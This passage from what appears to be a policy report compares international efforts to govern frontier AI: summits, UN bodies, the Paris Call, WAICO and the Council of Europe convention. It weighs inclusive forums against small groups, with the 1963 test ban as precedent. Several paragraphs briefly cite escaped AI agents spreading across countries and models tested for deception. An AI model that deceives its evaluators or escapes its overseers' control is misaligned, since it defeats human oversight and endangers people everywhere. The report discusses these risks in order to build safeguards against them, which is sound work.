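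According to AI Safety in China, the World Internet Conference report of November 2025 observed that only a small group of countries takes part in testing frontier models across borders. It proposed a wider system centred on the UN, with shared testing platforms and joint restrictions on AI in biological, chemical and nuclear work. Three weeks later, the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control that called for global governance by consensus. On misuse, the white paper highlighted the risk of AI combined with dual-use chemicals.

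No government has turned the red lines into a binding rule. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a separate campaign that began in September 2025, asked governments to agree on clear, verifiable limits with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Governments are far from doing so. The campaign's individual signatories include Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai. His signature may well be sincere, but Z.ai's lack of a safety framework and its release of GLM-5.3 are better evidence of what commercial pressure allows.

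### Everyone or only the capable states

A forum that includes every state has practical advantages as well as being fairer. An escaped agent can use a computer in any country, and a laboratory anywhere can alter an open-weight model. If only rich states belong to a warning system, the agent can spread longest in the countries that do not receive the warning. States that helped write a rule are also more likely to enforce it on companies that move there to avoid it.

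The main argument against such a forum is that it can produce binding rules or quick agreement, but rarely both. The General Assembly can pass a resolution over American opposition, but the United States need not obey it. A treaty binds only those who join, and the United States rejects global governance of AI. The need to satisfy many governments also shifts discussion away from frontier models, because countries with few data centres will sensibly ask for training and computing power before they ask for inspections in California. The summits in Paris and New Delhi moved in this direction.

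A small group could be limited to the states whose companies build frontier models, currently two. Their negotiators could discuss thresholds and inspections in detail, and each state would be giving up something of value. Agreement would be difficult because both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, according to Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted by ABC News. Even if they agreed, other states could object that two rivals had divided the technology between themselves in the name of safety. India made that complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The excluded states would have no reason to help, and some might host the computers of a company that wanted to avoid the limits.

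The existing small groups, the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies and the first signers of the Paris Call, leave out China. The Chinese institute summarised by PolicyCN cites the G7's AI process as an example of exclusive rule-making. That criticism is self-interested, but a safety standard without Chinese developers would not cover Kimi or GLM, the models hardest to recall.

The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban combined the two approaches. Larger conferences had failed for years to agree on a ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then finished a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow. They opened it to every state, and more than 100 signed within months. The treaty was useful even though France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for another decade or more.

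This example would be hard to copy for AI, because each side could detect most of the banned explosions from a distance, whereas nobody can see from abroad whether a company has tested a model for deception. The order of work still makes sense, since any limit on frontier models would mean little without both the United States and China, and they would have to agree to it first. Warnings about escaped agents, however, should be open to all countries from the start, because they lose much of their value when a country is left out.

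The table sets out how each attempt answers the four questions.

| Attempt | Who joined | Names loss of control? | Binding? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | From 27 to more than 80 countries; both the US and China in 2023 and 2026 | In 2023 and 2024 only | No | No |
| UN resolutions, 2024 | Adopted without a vote | No | No | No |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members; the US opposed the panel's appointment | Not in their mandates | No | The panel reviews science, not compliance |
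| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission; not the US, China, Russia or India | Described, but not by name | No | No, but it proposes an institution that could |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies at first; not the US, China, Russia or India | Yes | No | Outside evaluators, "where appropriate" |
| WAICO | 38 countries, including China and Russia | Not among its priorities | Yes, but with no known limits on AI | No known inspections |
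| BRICS statement, 2025 | China, Russia, India and other members | Not a priority | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | US, Britain, EU and others; not China, Russia or India | No | Yes, for states that ratify it, with exemptions for defence and national security | Members report to one another |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Chinese and Western scientists, no governments | Yes | No | No |
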